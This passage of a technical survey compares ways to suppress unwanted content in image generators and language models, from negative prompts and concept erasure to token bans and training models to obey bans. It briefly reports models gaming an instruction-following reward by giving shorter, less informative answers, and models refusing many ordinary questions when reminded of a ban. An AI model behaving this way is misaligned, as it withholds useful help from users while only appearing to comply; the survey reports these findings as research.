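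*Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) raises two further objections. First, the weight is very sensitive to small errors when the estimated probability is near 1. It is 99 times λ0 at 99% and 199 times λ0 at 99.5%, so an error of half a percentage point roughly doubles it, and programs have to cap the estimate. Second, the method needs a probability for "not a lamp", which is easy to define when there are only ten classes but ambiguous when the alternative is every other picture a prompt could describe.

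### Generators without ordinary guidance

A negative prompt works only in a generator that runs guidance, and some popular generators don't. Two 2024 versions of FLUX.1, Flux-Schnell and Flux-Dev, run without ordinary guidance, so Koulischer and colleagues were too broad when they wrote that year that all publicly available models relied on some form of negative prompting. They named Midjourney and Stable Diffusion as examples with a separate line for it. In November 2026, Gautam and colleagues described the negative-prompt box as a feature of "many diffusion interfaces", but they didn't list the commercial products that have one. Midjourney is the only commercial generator in their benchmark that is also among Koulischer and colleagues' examples, and the 2024 description may not fit its current version. Where a box exists, users have to fill it in every time, unless developers train the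 model to imitate the effect of negative guidance.

Flux-Schnell is one of a group of fast generators that finish a picture in one to eight steps. *Normalized Attention Guidance* (Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary guidance fails in them. With many steps, the predictions for the two prompts stay close together, and the difference between them is a small correction. With very few steps, each prediction is already close to a finished picture, and the two pictures may have completely different layouts, so exaggerating the difference between them produces severe visual errors.

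Their method, usually shortened to NAG, makes the correction inside the network's attention layers instead. These layers bring information from the text into the picture. The program computes their output for the main prompt (Z+) and for the negative prompt (Z−), then exaggerates the difference:

Z1 = Z+ + φ(Z+ − Z−)

The strength is φ. A large φ can produce numbers unlike any the network met in training, so two further steps rein them in. The first compares the size of Z1 with that of Z+ at each position, where size is the sum of the absolute values, and shrinks Z1 if the ratio R is above a limit τ. The second mixes the result with the original output:

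Z2 = Z1 × min(R, τ) ÷ R

final output = α × Z2 + (1 − α) × Z+

In the desk example, Z+ = (1, 0.5) and Z− = (0, 1). With φ = 4, τ = 2 and α = 0.5, which are also invented values, the first formula gives (5, −1.5), more than four times the size of Z+. The limit shrinks this to (2.3, −0.7), and mixing gives (1.7, −0.1). The result strengthens the desk and removes the lamp without extreme numbers. An earlier method that subtracted Z− without such limits produced broken images in Flux-Schnell even at low strength.

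NAG improved all seven generators in Chen and colleagues' main test on four measures of image quality and match to the prompt. When people compared Flux-Schnell's pictures with and without NAG, they preferred those with it by 25 percentage points for match to the prompt and 34 for appearance. But the main test used the same negative prompt throughout, "Low resolution, blurry", so it is evidence that NAG improves pictures, not that it removes unwanted objects. The evidence for removing objects is mostly examples, such as pictures of a dress under the sea in which the woman gradually disappears as φ rises. Chen and colleagues also show cases where NAG failed to suppress the target fully.

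The computing time NAG adds depends on the generator. NAG lengthens each step by 87% in the Flux models, not much less than the 100% that ordinary guidance would add, but by only 12% in the video generator Wan2.1.

### Rewriting the text embedding

Another approach changes the text encoder's output before image generation starts, so the user can keep writing "without". SupEOT, a method from 2024, weakens the unwanted concept in the vectors of the padding tokens that fill the unused part of a prompt. *Negation without Confusion* (Park, Singh and colleagues, 2026) argues that such methods fail when the unwanted thing is closely tied to the rest of the scene. Bread is easy to leave out of a room but harder to remove from a bakery, because the encoder's representation of "bakery" already contains it, and deleting everything related to bread can spoil the bakery.

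Their method, DeRO, has a language model write two sets of extra prompts. For "a bakery without bread", one set describes the scene as it should look, such as an empty bakery interior, and the other describes the bread. The text encoder turns both sets into vectors, and a standard technique called singular value decomposition finds the main direction that each set has in common. If S is the operation that keeps only the part of a vector along the wanted direction, and B does the same for the unwanted direction, the new embedding of the prompt x is:

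new x = (1 − B)S x + S(1 − B) x

The first term keeps the wanted part of the prompt and then deletes any bread left in it. The second does these steps in reverse order, which Park and colleagues say restores details of style that the first term loses.

In a test of DeRO on 480 prompts with negations, a program answered questions about each picture and scored it from 0 to 1. DeRO raised the average score from 0.460 to 0.595 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, where SupEOT reached 0.484, and from 0.512 to 0.610 for Stable Diffusion 3. The FLUX.1 results include a comparison with NAG.

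| Wording of the negation | FLUX.1 alone | With NAG | With DeRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| "without" | 0.250 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| "no" | 0.762 | 0.942 | 0.802 |
| "empty" | 0.450 | 0.820 | 0.951 |
| "missing" | 0.845 | 0.852 | 0.765 |
| Average of all six wordings | 0.661 | 0.826 | 0.842 |

Both methods help considerably with "without", which FLUX.1 alone handles worst. These results are also better evidence that NAG can exclude particular objects than Chen and colleagues' own scores are. DeRO's lead over NAG is too small to mean much, especially as NAG did better with "no" and "missing". In a study of 32 people, however, participants preferred DeRO's match to the prompt 54% of the time and NAG's 35%.

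DeRO's scores also vary with the extra prompts. On one test, they ranged from 0.503 to 0.711 depending on which language model wrote the prompts, how carefully the researchers prepared them and how they chose among them. That range is much wider than the gap between DeRO and NAG.

This sensitivity makes sense given the formula. Park and colleagues got their best results with a single direction for each set, so the new embedding is a mixture of just those two directions. Much of what reaches the image generator may therefore come from the description of an empty bakery, and little from the original "without bread". If so, DeRO works partly by substituting that description for the original prompt, and a user might get some of the benefit by simply describing the empty shelves. Park and colleagues don't report a comparison with that simpler prompt.

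## Trials of concept erasure

Concept erasure changes a model's weights so that it no longer produces a given concept for anyone. Developers use it for things they never want the model to draw, such as nudity or a living artist's style. A negative prompt affects only one image and leaves the model unchanged, so the next user can still ask for a lamp and get one.

Erasure can't serve an ordinary request. Someone who types "a desk without a lamp" wants no lamp in this picture but may want one in the next. Erasing lamps from the model would remove them for every user and every later prompt. Erasure also requires access to the model's weights, and it takes time. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) reports that five methods took between 30 and 3,000 seconds per concept. Some methods put the change into a small added module that a developer can remove, but someone still has to prepare a module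 for lamps first.

### Training a model to avoid a concept

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, which writes negative guidance into the weights. Like a negative prompt of fixed strength, it makes a picture less likely the more clearly the picture shows the concept. The model's new noise prediction for the concept should be:

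target = e0 − η(ec − e0)

As before, e0 is the model's prediction without a prompt and ec is its prediction with one, which here is the name of the concept. The number η sets the strength of the erasure. A program that uses a negative prompt must repeat this kind of subtraction for every picture. ESD instead trains the model to predict the target itself whenever the prompt names the concept.

The training needs the concept's name but no pictures. It uses two copies of the model, one of which stays frozen. The other copy starts to draw the concept, and the program stops it while the picture is still noisy. The frozen copy then predicts the noise twice, with and without the name, and the program combines the two predictions into a target. The program then adjusts the unfrozen copy so that its prediction for the concept moves closer to the target. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 of these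 steps for each concept.

In the simplified desk-and-lamp example, the model predicted (0, 1) for the prompt "lamp" and (0, 0) for an empty prompt. After training with η = 1, it predicts (0, −1) for "lamp". If its prediction for the empty prompt stays the same, guidance with w = 3 turns this into (0, −3), so the prompt "lamp" now pushes the picture away from lamps.

The results depend on which weights the training changes. A version called ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, which bring information from the prompt into the picture. It removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names Van Gogh and has little effect on other painters' styles. ESD-u changes the remaining weights of the denoising network and also removes some features of Van Gogh's style from pictures in other painters' styles.

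That wider effect is useful for removing nudity, which generators often produce when nobody asked for it. On 4,703 prompts known to bring out inappropriate content, ESD-u cut the number of pictures with exposed body parts from 796 to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which took 150,000 hours of processor time to train on filtered pictures, still produced 417 such pictures.

Gandikota and colleagues also compared erasure with negative prompts. They showed 13 people five real works by an artist and a sixth picture, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made the sixth.

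| Further picture | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Genuine work by the artist | 3.85 |
| Stable Diffusion's imitation | 3.21 |
| Genuine work by a similar artist | 3.16 |
| Imitation, with the artist's name as a negative prompt | 2.22 |
| Imitation, with Safe Latent Diffusion | 2.00 |
| Imitation, after ESD-x | 1.12 |

Erasure clearly hid the style best, but the test was hard for negative prompts because the main prompt asked for the artist by name and so overlapped with the negative prompt. A user who wanted to avoid the style would leave the name out.

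### Sending a name somewhere else

Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, replaces training with a calculation. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edited the matrices in the cross-attention layers that convert text into a form the denoising network can use. If c is the vector for a name and W is such a matrix, the network receives Wc. UCE looks for a new W that converts an erased name the way the old matrix converted a substitute, such as "art" for an artist's name. It also tries to leave a list of other names unchanged. The best W makes this sum as small as possible:

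sum over erased names of |Wc − W_old s|² + sum over preserved names of |Wc − W_old c|²

The vector s stands for the substitute. Because the sum contains only squares, it has an exact solution:

W = [sum over erased names of (W_old s)cᵀ + sum over preserved names of (W_old c)cᵀ] × [sum over all names of ccᵀ]⁻¹

Here cᵀ is the vector c written as a row, and ⁻¹ marks the inverse of a matrix. The edit takes less than a minute.

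The formula also explains the side effects. If two artists' names had identical vectors and a developer put one on each list, the best W would send both halfway between the substitute and the original. With long lists, names that are merely similar create the same kind of conflict.

UCE's developers compared it with ESD-u on ten kinds of object, including churches, golf balls and French horns. They erased one kind at a time and counted how often an image classifier recognised the requested object.

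| Requested object | Original model | ESD-u | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The erased one | 78.2% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| The other nine | 78.2% | 63.2% | 79.8% |

ESD-u did worst with churches, which the classifier still recognised 54.2% of the time. The method sometimes removed the crosses but left the building in place. Erasing the French horn worked almost perfectly, but recognition of the other nine objects fell from 75.8% to 49.4%.

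UCE's excellent results may be hard to reproduce. In this test, it cut recognition of golf balls to 0.8%, but *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a recognition rate of 80% after erasing golf balls with UCE, and suggests that UCE is sensitive to its settings and to the format of the text vectors. UCE also reduced nudity less than ESD-u did (49% compared with 64%), as one would expect of a method that changes only how the model responds to words.

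Erasing enough concepts damages the whole model. Erasing 100 artists lowered the score for how well pictures matched their prompts only from 31.3 to 30.1. Erasing 500 lowered it to 21.1 and raised the distance between the sets of generated and real pictures from 14.5 to 72.4.

### Newer methods

Dozens of methods have followed. In *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025) sort them by which part of the generator they change and how. They rate adversarial training of the denoising network, which trains on prompts that still produce the concept, as highly effective but bad for the model's general usefulness. They give small modules added to the text encoder the opposite ratings. These ratings are informed judgements, not measurements, and the survey's two tables sometimes rate the same combination differently.

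Much recent work tries to protect the concepts that aren't being erased. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) points out that existing methods usually encourage preservation with an extra term in the training objective, which doesn't guarantee it. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) attribute damage to other concepts to redirecting every erased concept to the same neutral substitute, and choose a different substitute for each one instead. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) still edits weights by calculation, but objects to adding a correction to them, as UCE does. It instead changes the directions of the network's neurons, on the view that these directions carry the meaning.

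Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, designed a method for larger generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, which they consider too expensive to retrain. These generators have a narrow layer between the text encoder and the part that makes the picture. Kumar and colleagues replace this layer with a small network that imitates it using many separate features, only a few of which are active for any one word. They then disable the features that respond to the unwanted concept. On FLUX, this removed styles up to 21 percentage points more accurately than earlier methods and preserved other concepts better.

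The best methods for removing a single named concept now score very high. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), a method called CeFlune kept Van Gogh's style out of 99% of test pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 92% for an earlier method, AdvUnlearn.

### Damage to other concepts

Researchers usually measure erasure in three ways. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026), for example, uses classifiers to check whether erased concepts still appear and whether unrelated ones still do, and also scores overall image quality and match to the prompts. A high score on the first measure means little alone, because a model that produced only grey squares would score perfectly.

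Stronger erasure generally does more damage. When ESD-u erased nudity with η = 1, it removed 83% of cases and lowered recognition of ordinary objects by 7%. With η = 10, it removed 92% of cases but lowered recognition by 34%.

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger losses with prompts that add details, such as "small red metallic chair". The researchers tested six methods, including ESD and UCE, on 79 kinds of object. Before erasure, the model's images matched the prompt about 92% of the time. Afterwards, the rate for concepts that should have survived was between 53% and 67.5%, and was highest for UCE. The losses were greatest for concepts close to the erased one. For instance, after the researchers erased "blue couch", the models could no longer draw a blue chair.

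This result is much worse than the one reported in the UCE paper, probably because the tests differ. French horns and golf balls have little in common, so erasing one is unlikely to affect the other, whereas Saha and colleagues deliberately included similar concepts. Wei and colleagues also found that most methods harmed similar concepts more than random ones. Yet most of the methods roughly matched or improved on the original model's general quality score. A generator can evidently lose the ability to draw a blue chair and still make good pictures, so the quality score alone would not reveal the damage.

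Erasure can also move a feature of the erased object onto something else in the picture, which Saha and colleagues call attribute leakage. Their prompts named two objects and gave the erased one a colour, size or material, as in a wooden bench and a bird. The bench disappeared, but the bird was sometimes made of wood. The attribute appeared on the wrong object in about 36% of pictures before erasure and in 52% to 62% afterwards.

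Wei and colleagues report that, as a side effect, the methods they tested made the generator more biased towards drawing men and white people when the prompt didn't specify gender or ethnicity. The size of the effect varied by method.

Most of these figures come from early versions of Stable Diffusion. Newer generators may be less affected, as Kumar and colleagues' results on FLUX suggest.

### Whether the concept is gone

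A model that never draws a dog when the prompt says "dog" may have lost its knowledge of dogs, or only the connection between the word and that knowledge. *VisualErase* (2026) describes many existing methods as redirecting target-related prompts to something else, which would leave the knowledge in place. UCE is explicitly designed to redirect prompts this way.

Prompts that describe a concept without naming it can help show whether a method has erased the concept or only blocked its name. Wei and colleagues erased "dog" and then asked for "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail", and the model produced dogs again. Most methods did noticeably worse with descriptions like this than with names. Psychologists similarly test suppressed memories with new cues, though in people the forgetting usually persists.

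Erasure has the same weakness with broad categories. After Saha and colleagues erased "vehicle", prompts for cars, buses and other vehicles still produced vehicles more than 91% of the time with every method, compared with 96% before erasure. An edit to the word "vehicle" doesn't necessarily affect the word "car". Developers could erase each variant too, and Saha and colleagues found that this worked better one at a time than all at once. But Kumar and colleagues warn that repeated edits of this kind build up and distort the model.

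The best evidence that a model's knowledge of a concept survives erasure comes from training the model further, as people often do to teach it new subjects. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained it on pictures of other celebrities. In a separate test, they erased cars, ships and birds, then trained the model on pictures of other objects. The table shows how often the erased concepts appeared on request for four of the seven erasure methods.

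| Method | Celebrities, after erasure | Celebrities, after further training | Objects, after erasure | Objects, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

The model can't have learned the erased celebrities' faces from the new pictures, which included none of them, so the faces must have survived in the weights. This is hard to reconcile with ESD's original claim to remove concepts permanently. In some cases an erased object appeared when the prompt hadn't asked for it. When Suriyakumar and colleagues prompted a model for an aeroplane, it drew a car, which had been erased.

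The further training used pictures of the same general kind as the erased ones, so these results don't show that every update brings concepts back. But Suriyakumar and colleagues prove, for a simplified linear model, that an erased concept will at least partly return if the new training changes the weights in a direction that overlaps with it at all.

Later studies agree that the outcome depends on the method. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning*, Van Gogh's style returned after ESD-u but not after ESD-x. The proposed explanation is that ordinary further training changes the same weights as ESD-u, so it can undo the erasure. Golf balls came back with less training than Van Gogh's style, perhaps because fewer weights have to change to restore an object. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) found that an abstract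 style clearly recovered after being erased with two older methods, but only slightly after being erased with the paper's own method.

UCE's erasures remain stable under further training, which is reassuring for a developer but doesn't show that UCE removes more than ESD does. UCE edits only the connection between words and pictures, and further training may leave that connection broken. Researchers have also deliberately restored erased concepts in several edited models.

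### Unlearning in language models

Xie and colleagues distinguish concept erasure from machine unlearning, which tries to undo the influence of particular training data, for example when a person has a legal right to have their data forgotten. In language models, the data might be a copyrighted book or someone's private details. Unlearning in these models also has a stricter standard, which is that the model should behave as if it had never read the material. Some methods are shared with image generation. For example, UCE extends MEMIT, a technique for editing facts in language models.

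Unlearning would remove too much to be a good way to enforce a ban in a prompt. A model that had never read about Paris would avoid the word, but it couldn't offer "the city on the Seine" instead. In Taboo, the forbidden words are closely related to the one the player is describing, so a model that had forgotten them all would probably give worse clues.

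## Trials of remedies for language models

Several remedies don't require unlearning. A user can reword a ban or tell the model what to produce instead. Someone who controls the program that runs the model can also block tokens, combine predictions from two prompts, train the model to obey bans, or check its drafts.

### Rewording the ban

Developers advise users to ask for what they want instead of naming what they don't want. Rana suggests three ways to keep "Paris" out without naming it: ban a whole category ("Do not mention any cities"), ask for general geographic terms, or ban the word that rhymes with "ferris". Rana didn't test any of these, but they are most promising for the minority of failures in which the ban raised the banned word's probability.

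Controlled tests of this advice are scarce. Besides its word-count test, *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* includes a test in which the answer had to contain a given keyword exactly once. Six models complied 77.4% of the time with a positive instruction, 55.3% with a direct prohibition and 44.3% with an "avoid" wording. The usual mistake was to omit the keyword. Across seven models, the share of answers without it rose from 22.8% with the positive wording to 58.9% with "avoid". The models may have taken the negative instruction as a ban on the keyword itself, in which case the wording suppressed too much.

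In another test, models had to reply only in JSON, a format that programs can read. They complied more often when the instruction used "avoid" (20.6% of the time) than when it was worded positively (13.1%). In the word-count test, even the double negative "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" did as well as the positive version.

Positive wording is therefore worth trying, but it isn't reliably better. None of these tests involved an outright ban on a word or subject, so they don't show whether "use general geographic terms" would keep Paris out of the output more often than "do not say Paris".

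### Giving the model a replacement

A specific substitute can help people keep a thought out of mind, and it seems to help language models too. The best example is from Tulu, which has over two million speakers in southern India but very little text online. Models asked to write Tulu tend to use words from Kannada, a related language with far more text. Devadiga and Chopra (2026), in *Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu*, gave three models a prompt with grammar rules and 50 Kannada words to avoid, each paired with a Tulu word to use instead. For "I", for example, the models were told never to use the Kannada *naanu* and always to use the Tulu *yān*. The table shows how many answers contained any of the 50 Kannada words.

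| Model | Plain request for Tulu | With grammar rules | With grammar rules and word pairs | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75% | 28% | 10% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 32% | 12% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% | 35% | 15% | 6% |

The full prompt also included sample answers and a checklist for the model to go through before answering. Removing only the word pairs raised the average from 6% to 21%.

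This is a good counterexample to the rule that bans fail. The models would otherwise have written the Kannada words, and naming those words in a ban still made them much rarer. But every ban came with a replacement, and Devadiga and Chopra didn't test bans or replacements separately, so instructions like "always use *yān*" may account for most of the drop.

The score also doesn't count Kannada words outside the list, which could have replaced the listed ones. Three native speakers rated the vocabulary at 4.4 out of 5 with the full prompt and 1.7 with the plain request, so the improvement extended beyond the list, though the grammar rules also contributed to it. When the researchers deliberately gave Gemini wrong grammar rules, 32% of its answers contained a listed word. The prompt was about 2,800 tokens long, and the answers still sounded translated.

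Peng and colleagues had the model plan its reasoning first, instead of ordering it not to reveal the answer it had seen. The model wrote a skeleton, a list of steps with labels such as "planning" and "inference". Each step described an operation without its result, as in "calculate the ratio". The model then wrote the full reasoning from the skeleton.

Peng and colleagues measured dependence on the answer. They also had a much larger model write reasoning by each method, trained Qwen3-8B on that reasoning, and tested the trained model on open-ended questions and multi-turn conversations.

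| Instruction | Dependence on the answer | Open-ended questions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 47.5 | 50.8 | 38.2 |
| "Do not reveal the answer until the end" | 52.5 | 51.5 | 35.5 |
| A stronger version of that ban | 52.7 | 52.8 | 33.0 |
| Skeleton first | 33.3 | 56.3 | 39.4 |

The skeleton did better than both bans on every measure. But it added a planning stage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the ban. A skeleton prompt that kept the ban would help separate the two effects. The method also has limits, since Qwen3-8B's score on a set of competition maths problems fell from 70.0% to 40.0% after training on the skeleton version, compared with 33.3% after training on the unrestricted reasoning.

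A replacement can have its own side effects. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models play users with a high or low taste for risk and make unrelated choices, such as the colour of a phone case. When the prompt stated that the user had no particular colour preference, the taste for risk still noticeably shifted the choice in 38% to 76% of scenarios, depending on the model. When the prompt gave a definite preference, it did so in at most 3.6% of scenarios. Like a ban, a statement of no preference leaves open what the model should do, although it doesn't forbid anything.

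However, a preference for muted colours also made some models choose fewer risky options, although the description of the user's taste for risk hadn't changed. In one model, the effect of that description on risky choices fell to 82% of its original size.

### Banning tokens

A program can make a token impossible by setting its logit to minus infinity, because its exponential in the softmax formula is then zero. The other tokens share out the probability that the banned ones lose:

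new P(token) = old P(token) ÷ (1 − total old P of the banned tokens)

In this invented example, a model is about to name the capital of France.

| Next token | No ban | "Paris" banned | "Paris", "paris" and "Par" banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| paris | 4% | 40% | 0% |
| Par | 2% | 20% | 0% |
| The | 3% | 30% | 75% |
| Lyon | 1% | 10% | 25% |

Banning only the token "Paris" leaves "paris" available, and the model can still spell "Paris" by following "Par" with "is". Banning "Paris", "paris" and "Par" prevents both, but it also stops the model from starting "Parliament" with "Par". The model can still write "The city on the Seine", because a paraphrase or a synonym uses different tokens. The ban also raises the probability of a false answer, "Lyon", from 1% to 25%.

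*Don't Say It!* tested two ways of blocking forbidden words in the game of Taboo. The first blocked tokens in advance if they matched the beginning of a forbidden word or a related form. The second let the model finish each word, compared the word's stem with the forbidden ones, and went back to try again if they matched. The table shows how many descriptions followed the rules.

| Model | Ban in the prompt | Tokens blocked in advance | Words checked as written |
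|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 91.2% | 98.5% | 96.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b, answering immediately | 72.2% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning first | 97.4% | 92.3% | 87.1% |

Blocking almost eliminated the forbidden words, so in nearly all the remaining failures the model said the word it was supposed to describe. The instructions hadn't explicitly ruled that out, and with the usual clues blocked, the answer was one of the few informative words left.

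People guessed the word from 38% of the descriptions written with blocking and 23% of those written under a ban in the prompt. This suggests that blocking need not make descriptions worse, but the test had only about 160 guesses, and any description that gave the word away would have inflated the result.

Blocking in advance can also remove far too much. One card forbade the Italian phrase "per la miseria", which contains "per" ("for") and "la" ("the"). The program blocked 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions.

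Devadiga and Chopra point out that most commercial model services accept only text, so their users often can't block tokens. When they tried hard constraints on Llama, 12% of answers still contained a listed Kannada word, twice as many as with their full prompt. A complete block would have left none, so some spellings presumably got through.

### Guidance for text

Classifier-free guidance, the method behind negative prompts for images, can also work on a language model's logits. For each token, the program computes the logits with and without the ban, then combines them using the same formula, so a guidance weight w above 1 exaggerates the ban's effect. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the only possible tokens are "Paris" and "The".

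| Setting | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "The" | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 5 | 1 | 98% |
| Ban, w = 1 | 3 | 2 | 73% |
| Ban, w = 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 38% |
| Ban, w = 2 | 1 | 3 | 12% |

Guidance could strengthen a ban that works too weakly. But if naming the target has raised its logit, guidance will raise it further. A safer version would compare the ban with a prompt that asks for the target. Both prompts would name the target, so the effect of naming it would largely cancel out in the comparison.

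Sanchez and colleagues described guidance for language models in 2023. Castricato, Lile and colleagues tested it on chatbots told to avoid a subject in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024), and found that a weight of 1.5 had minimal effect. This result covers only one weight, and in the invented example a weight of 2 does much more than 1.5. Guidance also roughly doubles the computation for each token.

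*DUET* (Li, Li and Que, 2026) uses the same calculation during training instead. It combines the logits with and without the ban and trains a model to imitate the result, so the finished model runs only once per token.

### Training models to obey bans

Castricato and colleagues wanted a chatbot that would avoid whatever subject its current prompt forbade. They built a training set of 162,000 conversations around pairs of alternatives, such as Nike and Adidas. A language model wrote conversations in which a chatbot ended up mentioning the forbidden subject. The same model then criticised the chatbot's last reply and rewrote it to steer back to the permitted subject.

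They then trained two open models, both called OpenHermes, on the original and rewritten replies with direct preference optimisation, which minimises:

loss = −log σ(β × [g(rewritten reply) − g(original reply)])

g(reply) = log(P(reply) now ÷ P(reply) before training)

As before, σ turns any number into a probability, and β controls how closely the model stays to its earlier behaviour. The loss falls when the rewritten reply becomes more likely relative to the original. The main difference between the two replies is the forbidden subject, so the training concentrates on it.

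The table shows how often each model mentioned the subject in test conversations designed to bring it up.

| Model | No ban | Ban in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33% | 36% |
| The same, after training | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
| The same, after training | 34% | 15% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

Before training, the ban did not reduce mentions in either OpenHermes model, and the small rise in the 7B model is weak evidence of immediate enhancement. After training, the ban roughly halved mentions, while the rate without a ban stayed the same. The models had therefore learned to respond to the instruction rather than to avoid the subjects in general. GPT-4 judged the replies and counted indirect mentions too, so the improvement probably includes some reduction in leakage. Scores on general tests hardly changed.

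The test topics were new to the models, but the test conversations came from the same process as the training data, and every ban named a topic to discuss instead. Castricato and colleagues left bans on several topics at once for later work.

Li and colleagues trained on a wider range of bans, including ones on private information and business procedures. They used two copies of a teacher model and gave the ban to only one. Both copies predicted each token of an answer that the student model had written. Where their predictions differed most, the ban must have been the cause, so the training concentrated on those tokens. It moved the student toward the copy that had the ban and away from the other.

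A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model complied with 41.5% of the bans before this training and 72.3% afterwards. It also gave useful answers to 93% of the ordinary questions, up from 79%. Training without the amplified logits as a target raised compliance to only 63.7%. Leaving out the part of the training that protects ordinary answers cut useful answers to 62%, because the model refused too much.

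This training had a smaller advantage over simpler methods in a newer Qwen model, where it reached 83.8% compliance, compared with about 81% for ordinary imitation of a teacher. On an outside test of system prompts, the share of requirements the 1.5-billion-parameter model met rose only from 30.4% to 34.4%, so much of the gain may be specific to the kinds of ban used in training.

Another approach is reinforcement learning on instructions that a program can check. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), the reward is the weighted sum of scores for the requirements that the answer meets. The requirements in this kind of training can include bans, such as those on certain words, full stops and exclamation marks in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026).

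A model can earn such a reward without being useful. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), compliance rose quickly under a reward of this type, but the answers became much shorter and less informative. Bans are especially easy to satisfy by saying less. Direct preference optimisation had not improved compliance in the same project, although it did in Castricato and colleagues' experiment. The paired replies in that experiment differed mainly in the forbidden subject, which may explain the different result.

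Training one permanent ban into a model can damage its knowledge. Agarwal (2026, *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version learned from recipes with these ingredients replaced, and another was rewarded for leaving them out. Both avoided all five ingredients in about 90% of answers about their own cooking, up from 4%.

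But the models also mentioned the ingredients less often when asked what a professional chef would use. The original model included at least one of them for 93% of dishes, compared with 36% after training on replacements and 14% after training with the reward. The reward had penalised the words regardless of who was supposed to be cooking. Agarwal tried a second reward that favoured the ingredients in answers to questions about chefs, and the model went back to using them almost everywhere.

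### Checking a draft

A program can search a finished answer for a forbidden word and ask for another answer if it finds one. Retrying helps less than the average failure rate suggests, because failures cluster on particular questions. If a model broke a ban 44% of the time on every question, three independent attempts would all fail 9% of the time (0.44³). If it instead failed 80% of the time on half the questions and 8% on the other half, the average would still be 44%, but all three attempts would fail about 26% of the time.

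A search for exact words also misses paraphrases, so enforcing a ban on a subject requires a model to check the text. But models don't always revise well. Castricato and colleagues had to discard conversations in which the rewritten reply still mentioned the forbidden subject. Rewriting also worked worse when the model could see the plan that led to the mention, so they removed the plan. A model revising a draft may do better if it sees the draft and the rule without the notes behind the draft.

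Models can also check themselves before answering. Removing the checklist from the Tulu prompt raised the share of answers with forbidden words from 6% to 10% on average, but removing the word pairs had a much larger effect. Reasoning before answering, which may include such checks, helped gpt-oss-20b far more in Taboo.

Too much attention to a ban can make a model refuse harmless requests. Li and colleagues started Qwen3-8B's answers with a short reminder to comply with the ban and to decide carefully whether to answer or refuse. Compliance rose from 64.5% to 80.2%, but the share of ordinary questions that got useful answers fell from 86% to 46%.

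### Which remedy fits which failure

The entries below combine these test results with what each mechanism should do where no one has measured it.

| Remedy | Under-suppression | Priming | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive wording without the target's name | Helps only if the new wording makes another answer more likely | Removes the cause | Depends on how much the new wording rules out |
| Ban with a replacement | Strong results in Tulu, though the ban's own share is unknown | The target's name is still in the prompt | Steers toward acceptable content, but the replacement has its own associations |
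| Token ban | Stops every spelling it covers | Keeps the word out, even if naming it made it more likely | Little protection; can push the model toward related words |
| Guidance | Should strengthen a weak ban, but had minimal effect in one test | Can make it worse, unless both prompts name the target | May also lower related words |
| Training on many different bans | Roughly halved mentions in two models | Can teach a model to suppress a word despite its name in the prompt | Can help if the training examples also avoid indirect mentions |
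| Checking and revising | Catches many failures, but hard questions may fail repeatedly | Catches the word after it appears | Helps only if the checker looks for related content |
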